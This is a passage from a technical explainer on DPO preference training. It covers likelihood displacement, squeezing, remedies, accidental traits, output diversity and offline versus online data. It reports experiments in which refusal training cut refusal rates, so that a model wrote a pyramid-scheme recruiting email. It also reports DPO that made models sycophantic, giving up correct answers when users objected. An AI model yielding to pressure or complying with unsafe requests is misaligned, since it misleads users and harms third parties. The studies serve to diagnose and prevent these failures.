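| Yes | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The margin has grown by 1.25, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained the most. Subtracting one unembedding from the other cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder can have little to do with "No". In Gemma 2B, the difference between the two real unembeddings had a component of length 0.16 along the direction of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

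The example leaves out that training also changes the unembeddings, which on its own would make "No" more likely. Displacement occurs when the movement of h outweighs this effect.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues proved that displacement also depends on how closely the hidden states of the two responses align. They turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states at every position in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

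CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The first term is the dot product of the two sums, which is large when the model represents the two responses similarly. The second is the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score predicts more displacement. If H_w is (2, 1), a rejected response with H_l = (2, 2) scores 6 − 5 = 1, and one with H_l = (−1, 2) scores 0 − 5 = −5. The score simplifies the theory by giving every pair of positions the same positive weight, although only about 69% of the true weights were positive.

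To test the score, the team used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a set of human comparisons, then trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that likelihood rose. The team also tried two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and a comparison of only the final hidden states, but neither predicted these changes.

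Length explains part of the result. Nearly all the hidden states in these models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response has a larger H_l and a higher score. One of the lowest-scoring pairs set a 508-token recipe for crab bisque against a 16-token non-answer. The tests did not include a simple comparison of lengths, which might have predicted displacement nearly as well. For filtering, the team used a version that replaces each sum with an average:

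(H_w / |y_w|) · (H_l / |y_l|) − ‖H_w / |y_w|‖²,

where |y| is the number of tokens.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues got the most worrying result when they tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from the model being trained for each of about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

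After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. In both sampled responses, Llama initially refused to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training on that pair of refusals.

The models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Such pairs resemble a preference for "No" over "Never". Training made the slightly worse refusal less likely, but it also made the better one less likely. Training only on pairs of two compliant responses did similar damage.

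The team used the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate in the original OLMo recipe. With a lower rate, the model might have lost fewer refusals. SafeDPO's models were nearly always safe even though some of their training pairs contained two safe responses, perhaps because other pairs contrasted safe responses with unsafe ones. Pairs of two refusals can still be useful, but they should not dominate the data.

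### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation. When training lowers the probability of one token, the softmax function (which turns logits into probabilities) shifts most of the lost probability to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

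This example has four possible tokens, of which B is the chosen one and D is the rejected one. A gradient step of size 1 against D lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises the logit of every other token by that token's probability. The last column also includes an equal step in favour of B.

| Token | Before | Step against D | Steps against D and for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
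| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

D had only 0.01 to lose, but the step against it moved 0.10 to A, mostly at the expense of B and C.

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, DPO made the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. Each token was predicted from the chosen text before it, so together the tokens do not form a single coherent response. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the training data, which shows that the model had become much more certain of its top choices. This certainty makes repetitive output more likely.

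The last column of the table illustrates an objection from Razin and colleagues. They proved that if the hidden state is fixed and both responses are single tokens, the chosen token can never become less likely, because the push towards it cancels the squeezing. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain why training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" makes "No" less likely. In longer responses, the push and the squeezing act after different preceding text and need not cancel, so squeezing may still contribute.

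*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", because the weight in the DPO gradient fades but often not enough to limit the push against that response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that methods such as GRPO also push some responses down, so the issue is not unique to offline training.

Both explanations support using pairs of responses that the model could plausibly write, which limits squeezing, and that differ clearly in the behaviour that matters.

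### Adding an SFT term or a DPOP penalty

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term, as CPO does:

L_DPO − λ log π(y_w|x).

The extra term always pushes the chosen response up. Whether that is enough depends on λ.

DPOP (DPO-Positive), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [margin − λ × max(0, −chosen log-ratio)]).

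With λ = 5, the DPOP penalty in the opening example is 5 × 5 = 25, which reduces the effective margin from 10 to −15 and raises the loss from 0.313 to 1.70. If both responses had ended at −118, the chosen log-ratio would be 2, so the penalty would be zero and the loss would remain 0.313. DPO gives a loss of 0.313 in both cases.

(A newer method has the same abbreviation. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* penalises the response that the reference model would give by always choosing its most likely token. The penalty applies only while the policy finds the chosen response less likely than the rejected one.)

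### Filtering the pairs

In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared the SFT term with two changes to the data. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones, each contrasting a refusal with a compliant answer from a varied set of models.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
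|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Prevented the fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger gain than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Prevented the fall |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. The probability they lost presumably went to other refusals. A team that judged these runs by the chosen log-probability alone would have rejected the better run.

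The filter kept only about 18 pairs, so some of its benefit may come from less training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the damage back. Most of the pairs it removed had two responses of the same type. For a behaviour with clear labels, a developer could therefore start by limiting such pairs, without computing hidden states. Nobody has yet shown that CHES filtering improves general chat training.

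### SFT on both responses

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, so lowering their probability has a weaker squeezing effect. The table shows how often two judges preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a model that had ordinary SFT and the same DPO training.

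| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The judges agree that there is a gain but disagree on its size. The method suits data in which both responses are reasonable. It would be a poor choice for safety data, because it first teaches the model to write the unsafe answers.

### Changing the distance penalty

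In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL divergence. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Let t be a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. The response's share of the penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at about t = 0.37 instead of at t = 1. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best policy for this objective gives every response in the dataset at most about 37% of its reference probability.

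SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at t = 1, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Its loss scores each response as β × (log t)/t instead of β × log t. If the rejected response's log-ratio is −2 and the chosen one's is 0, the gap between the scores at β = 0.1 is 1.48, compared with 0.2 under DPO. A small change in the log-ratios is therefore enough to make the loss low.

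The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and measured win rates against the untrained model.

| Passes | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but barely improved on the starting model. This may be because (log t)/t peaks at log t = 1, so the loss stops raising the chosen response's probability once its log-ratio reaches 1. The team used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might help.

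### Other recent methods

Several newer methods change how training handles the rejected response. ACPO limits displacement by holding the chosen response's implicit reward steady while the rejected one's falls. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that avoids them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tries small changes to the weights to find ones that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It argues that pairs unsuited to a margin loss can still be informative when used this way, so discarding them may be wasteful.

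There is little basis yet for ranking these methods. Improving the preference pairs is the first thing to try, followed by adding an SFT term or using DPOP if the chosen responses are worth imitating.

### When displacement is harmless or useful

The ideal policy sometimes makes a chosen response less likely. In the earlier example with three responses, B loses probability because C is even better. If B were the chosen response and A the rejected one, displacement would occur even if training worked perfectly. This can also happen in delta learning, where the chosen response may be worse than the model's usual answer.

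In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO's chosen responses had become less likely after one pass through the data, but its win rate was slightly higher than SquaredPO's, and the two scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Making rejected responses less likely can also contribute to learning. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that, outside the training distribution, training against rejected responses influenced the result more than training towards chosen ones in the later part of DPO training.

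### What to log and when to stop

The average margin hides displacement, so a team should track the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately. Dividing each by the response's length in tokens makes it easier to interpret. A log-ratio of −50 means that each token is, on average, about 90% as likely as before in a 500-token answer, but only about 8% as likely in a 20-token refusal.

The share of chosen responses with negative log-ratios is also a useful early warning. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three passes.

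To find out which responses are gaining probability, the team can track a few fixed examples that are not in the data. For refusal training, these could be a reworded refusal and the opening of a compliant answer. The team should also sample new answers at each checkpoint and measure the target behaviour directly. With 200 unsafe prompts and a refusal rate near 75%, a fall of 10 percentage points is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

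| Pattern | Action |
|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | Continue |
| Both fall, but the target behaviour and sampled answers hold up or improve | Continue, and check more often |
| Both fall, and the win rate falls too | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Both fall, and answers become repetitive | Stop, then lower the learning rate or replace rejected responses that the model finds very unlikely |
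| Both fall, and the opposite behaviour becomes more likely | Stop at once, then remove pairs whose responses show the same behaviour |

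## Traits learned from the pairs by accident

A preference label records which response the judge preferred but not why. DPO therefore makes a policy more likely to produce any trait that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, including traits the judge never considered.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, deliberately introduced such a trait by ending every response in UltraFeedback with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They then simulated annotators who favoured some names. When two responses were equally good, these annotators chose the one with a favoured name about 70% of the time. DPO training raised the policy's probability of signing with a favoured name from 0.5 to 0.96.

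Their remedy adds a bias term to β times the margin when only one of the two responses has the trait, so that this term, rather than the policy, can account for the annotators' bias. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but the developer has to name the trait first. Ferrara and colleagues also proved that it is impossible to tell from votes alone whether a trait makes responses better or every annotator wrongly favours it, so somebody has to decide.

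Pairs from two fixed models are especially likely to contain accidental traits, because every habit that separates the models also separates chosen from rejected responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how well a single trait predicts the label. If a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones have the trait, a rule that looks only at the trait picks the chosen response with accuracy

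½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|.

Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other model in 30%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models does not lower this percentage.

### Length

Length is the best-known accidental trait. *Olmo 3* attributes it to judges and pairing rules that treat more information as more helpful. Larger models also tend to write more, so pairing a large model with a small one has a similar effect. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen 3 4B with the 0.6B version, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, by a median of 510 characters. But their OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias, so the bias is worth measuring.

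DPO can turn a small difference between chosen and rejected responses into a large change in the model's output. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human comparisons. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still when β was small.

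Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little correlation with length on the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the reward is biased towards length outside the training data. Part of this effect may be arithmetic, because the average log-ratio per token tends to be positive on the policy's own text, so the total grows with length even if the policy has no bias towards long answers. The doubled answers are stronger evidence of a bias towards length.

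Their remedy subtracts α points of reward for every token. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

−log σ(β × margin + α × [chosen length − rejected length]).

With a length penalty of α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.27 in the gradient, instead of the usual 0.50. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The penalty also changes the optimum. A response that is 100 tokens longer must win more than 73% of comparisons before the ideal policy raises its probability relative to the other response.

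Models trained with the penalty at a small β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO models trained at β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers, but this bias cannot explain the gain because the answers were equally short. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The run with a penalty kept improving for two passes.

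Other methods handle length in the loss. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the likelihood depends on length, which shortened outputs by 10% to 40%. Neither method corrects other biases, such as a preference for lists.

The Olmo team filtered its data to reduce length bias. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This limit reduces the bias but may not remove it, since the chosen response could still be 80 tokens longer in every pair. Given how small the length difference was in Park and colleagues' data, a team should also measure the length of the trained model's answers.

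Longer answers are useful when the extra tokens contain reasoning. Length control lowered Olmo 3's scores on the maths tests AIME and MATH, but the team accepted this because they almost always preferred the shorter answers when reading the outputs. At 7 billion parameters, the more concise model did better after reinforcement learning, which limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. *Olmo 3* suggests that a concise model makes better use of a fixed token limit.

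### Formatting

Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems. It used only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, and ignored length. Guessing would score 50%, but the classifier scored 83% on answers from one pair of models and 100% on answers from another.

An overall average can hide a trait that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses within each subject. Suppose the chosen model uses bold text in 90% of maths answers and 10% of stories, while the rejected model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths answers and stories, bold text predicts nothing across the dataset, but within either subject its presence or absence identifies the chosen response 90% of the time.

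The team then compared single-pair data with the original judged data for OLMo 2 1B. The original pairs raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while pairs from two models lowered it by 0.1 on average. The size rule did much worse here than Geng and colleagues reported. Accidental traits are a plausible reason, since models trained on single-pair data learned to order the training pairs more accurately without improving on the benchmarks. But Curci and colleagues did not remove the traits and train again, so differences in response quality could also explain part of the gap.

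### A model that gives in to pressure

Models can accidentally learn some traits that are not visible in the text of the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, taken from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

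The rate for Olmo 3 7B was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning barely changed it. Yet the DPO data seemed harmless. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and 11 conversations included a factual correction by the user, none of which showed a model giving up a correct answer. A model judge rated every pair for agreement with the user and found it in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 11% of the time.

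Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise to the half of the data in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected ones. The larger model's sycophancy rate was 13.6% and the smaller one's was 0.6%. The team then trained 15 more models, using the same prompts but responses from different source models. The table shows some of the results. Every model started from the SFT model, which had a rate of 12.5%.

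| Chosen over rejected | Rate of chosen model | Rate of rejected model | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B over 4B | 13.6% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

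The first and last rows use the same responses with the labels reversed. In the first row, the trained model became far more sycophantic than either source, much as the model in the bold-heading experiment went beyond both kinds of response in its data.

The logarithm of the ratio between the source models' rates predicted the trained model's rate well, with an R² of 0.76, which means that it accounted for 76% of the variation. There is a theoretical reason to use this ratio. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the score that best explains the labels is

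log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R would write response y. Blank and colleagues extend this from the responses in the data to the act of giving in. The extension is a guess, because the pairs contain no examples of that act.

Larger models are often more sycophantic, so some of the correlation may come from size or ability. The Qwen 14B and 4B models had similar rates of sycophancy, but training a model to prefer the 14B model's responses almost doubled its rate, while training it to prefer the 4B model's responses halved it. Size cannot explain everything, though, because in the OLMo 2 pair the smaller model was more sycophantic, and training the model to prefer its responses raised the rate.

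### Other losses and filters

KTO, APO-zero, APO-down, IPO, ORPO and SimPO all produced rates of 32% or more on the full Olmo data. (The APO-down figure is doubtful because the model gave no readable answer to about half of the objections.) SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate to only 21%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, and changing the preference loss does not remove that contrast.

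Filtering out individual pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after DPO to find a direction associated with the change, then removed the 60,000 pairs that pointed most strongly in that direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour.

The researchers also tried to find the most sycophantic pairs by checking which ones matched the model's preferences more closely when a prompt told it to yield to pressure. Training on the top 25,000 pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 percentage points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. The sycophancy appears to come from a weak pattern across many pairs.

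### What causes the sycophancy

The reversed labels are good evidence of cause, since the prompts, responses and starting model stayed the same. An experiment with Tülu 3 8B supports the result. Training on its original DPO data, which came from many models, lowered its sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. With the same prompts but responses from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

It is less clear what the models learned. Blank and colleagues tested six further objections and found that the results change when the user suggests a particular wrong answer.

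| Olmo 3 7B model | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After the original DPO stage | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs alone | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |

The SFT model already gave in almost every time the user named an answer, so DPO could hardly make this worse. The model trained on reversed labels also gave in often. It may have learned to repeat its answer unless the user supplied another, as Qwen 3 0.6B tends to do. The experiments show that the choice of source models is a cause of the change, but not which features of their responses are responsible.

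DPO played a smaller role in other tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families. The table shows how often Olmo 3 7B gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and flattered them when giving personal advice.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 60.5% | 63.8% |
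| Agreeing with opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Social flattery | 83.9% | 87.9% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT cause most sycophancy. Their first test resembles Blank and colleagues' test but uses open questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals. The model already failed it most of the time after SFT. Both sets of results can be true, because SFT can leave a model that yields to strong pressure, and DPO on certain pairs can then make it yield to weak pressure too.

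### Less varied answers

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Each pair only marks one response as better than another, so it doesn't measure variety across many responses to the same prompt. As with the value questions discussed earlier, even a modest preference for one of two good stories can lead the ideal policy to write that one almost every time.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from each 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint and measured how much they differed in meaning. For the Instruct version, averaged over 15 tasks, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 23%, more than a third of what SFT had left. For the Think version, SFT removed 62% and DPO only 4%. The effect of DPO depends on the data and on how varied the model still is. *Fine-Tuning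 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model can be too varied as well as too uniform, and that fine-tuning can correct either.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. For creative writing, the final models produced the equivalent of 2.6 distinct stories in 16 attempts, down from 6.9. However, a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

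A higher sampling temperature adds variety but can produce nonsense. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead changes how developers select pairs, so that the chosen responses are diverse as well as good. This makes most sense for tasks such as fiction and brainstorming, where users want several different answers.

### Checks before training

Reading the pairs would not have revealed the sycophancy problem, so an audit should also test the source models and a trial version of the trained model.

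1. **Compare the source models.** Run each one through tests of the traits that would matter in the finished product, such as sycophancy or unsafe compliance. Look at the ratio of their rates as well as the difference, since 13.6% and 0.6% are both low but differ more than twentyfold. If many models wrote the responses, average the rates on each side, weighted by how many responses each model contributed.
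2. **Compare the responses.** Measure length and formatting on each side, separately for each subject. Then train a simple classifier on these features alone. If it predicts the label well, balance the features or add more source models. Curci and colleagues found that pairs from nine models, without a judge, gave better average results than single-pair data for three of four trained models.
3. **Train a small run, but not too small.** In Blank and colleagues' tests, 10,000 Qwen pairs raised sycophancy from 12.5% to only 14.3%, which a team could easily dismiss. The rate was 17.9% with 20,000 pairs and 27.3% with 50,000. Two sizes of run are therefore more informative than one, because they show whether the trait is growing.
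4. **Repeat the run with the labels reversed.** If the trait rises with the original labels and falls with the reversed ones, the contrast in the pairs is responsible. If it rises both times, the cause is more likely to be the prompts or something both responses share. Check general ability too. The reversed Qwen labels lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer, and a broken model can appear free of an unwanted trait.

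## Fixed data or fresh samples

During training, a policy starts to produce responses unlike those in its preference pairs. If some of these are bad, a fixed dataset contains nothing to correct them. Fresh samples from the policy would reveal the mistakes, but generating and judging them takes time and money.

### Responses outside the data

Very different policies can have the same DPO loss, as an earlier section showed. In this example, the data contain only one pair, with A preferred to B, and C is a bad response that the reference model almost never gives.

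| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 3.80 |

Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. RLHF would penalise policy 2 much more, because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. Fresh comparisons would also expose the problem. Policy 2 gives response C 89% of the time, so a new batch of samples would soon include it, and a judge would prefer A. The new pair has a margin of −6.1, which at β = 0.1 gives a loss of 1.04, well above the 0.693 at which every pair starts.

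*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of drift in small networks trained on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

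A gain for unseen responses can also be an improvement. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numbers that also determined its quality. The pairs covered 50 of them, and the best response was among the other 50. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely, even while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In another simulation, the responses had no features in common, so the pairs carried no information about unseen ones. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although their quality was random. (A three-response illustration in the same paper has its rewards the wrong way round. As printed, the unseen response that should gain probability is the worst of the three.)

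### The coverage result

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that a policy might give. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the data and measure coverage by

C = the largest value of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

Global coverage requires C to stay below some limit for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every response a reasonable probability. Local coverage applies this limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

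They proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while RLHF needs only local coverage. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most about C × √ε. Here C is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local one for RLHF, and the local constant is never larger than the global one. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy cannot exceed 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit outside the data.

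This is a weaker case for RLHF in practice. A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage holds, but if one response has a probability of 10⁻⁵², C can reach 10⁵² and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. RLHF's guarantee is also loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy allows a response to become up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model's scores had no limit. The theorem shows which mistakes are possible with fixed data, but a typical DPO run may not make them.

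They tested part of the explanation with a method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the ordinary DPO loss, using fresh samples that need no labels. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a KL divergence of 69 and a win rate of 44.4% after DPO, compared with 49 and 50.5% after HyPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. PPO still did better on the summaries, so the missing penalty accounts for only part of DPO's disadvantage.

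### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO adds fresh pairs without switching to another loss. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a preference model on the original pairs.
2. Take a set of new prompts and have the current policy write several responses to each.
3. Use the preference model to pick the best and worst response to each prompt.
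4. Run DPO on these new pairs.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the updated policy and more prompts.

In their own experiments, they ran three rounds with eight responses per prompt and used a third of the prompts in each round.

Some teams also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which weakens the constraint. If the rewards stay the same and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.033. A team that resets the reference model should also measure the KL divergence from the original SFT model.

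### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue and safety using Llama 2 7B, and on competitive programming using Code Llama 34B. The helpfulness scores are relative to an existing safety-trained model, and the programming score is based on up to ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
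| Safety data, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of the dialogue models, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, with the rest ties. This reverses the 2023 result, in which DPO beat PPO.

In the safety experiments, DPO's results depended heavily on how well the data matched the model. When DPO started from a model that had not seen the safety data, only 55.4% of the trained model's responses were safe. SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, which used fresh pairs of the model's own responses judged by a reward model, reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but the resulting model was still much less helpful than the one trained with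 PPO.

The programming result is harder to interpret. The DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, and its score of exactly zero suggests that training collapsed. An earlier section showed that DPO on a model's own attempts can slightly improve coding, so this result is poor evidence of what a well-tuned run would achieve.

PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% after SFT but only 18.0% after a basic version of PPO. Normalising the advantage estimates, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%. A team without time for this tuning might do better with DPO.

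Ivison, Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison across many datasets and tests in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They also varied PPO's reward model and training prompts. Developers can change either to improve PPO without collecting more preference pairs.

### How often to refresh the data

A team can generate new responses at intervals, a middle option between a fixed dataset and fully online training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the interval while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained separate models for maths, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored the responses. GPT-4o judged the chat tests, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

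| Updates before the generating model catches up | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online DPO) | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| 1 (GRPO) | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

For maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the small differences between the refreshed versions mean little. For chat, an interval of 100 was unstable, but an interval of 10 captured most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 40% of it on Arena-Hard.

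This is strong evidence for refreshing the data, because the offline run had two advantages that many offline runs lack. The starting model wrote the responses used for training, and the same program or reward model judged them as in the other runs. The remaining difference was that the offline run did not collect new responses as the policy changed.

Longer intervals also save time. With 100 updates between refreshes, the software can generate responses for all of them in parallel, so the training processors don't have to wait for each batch.

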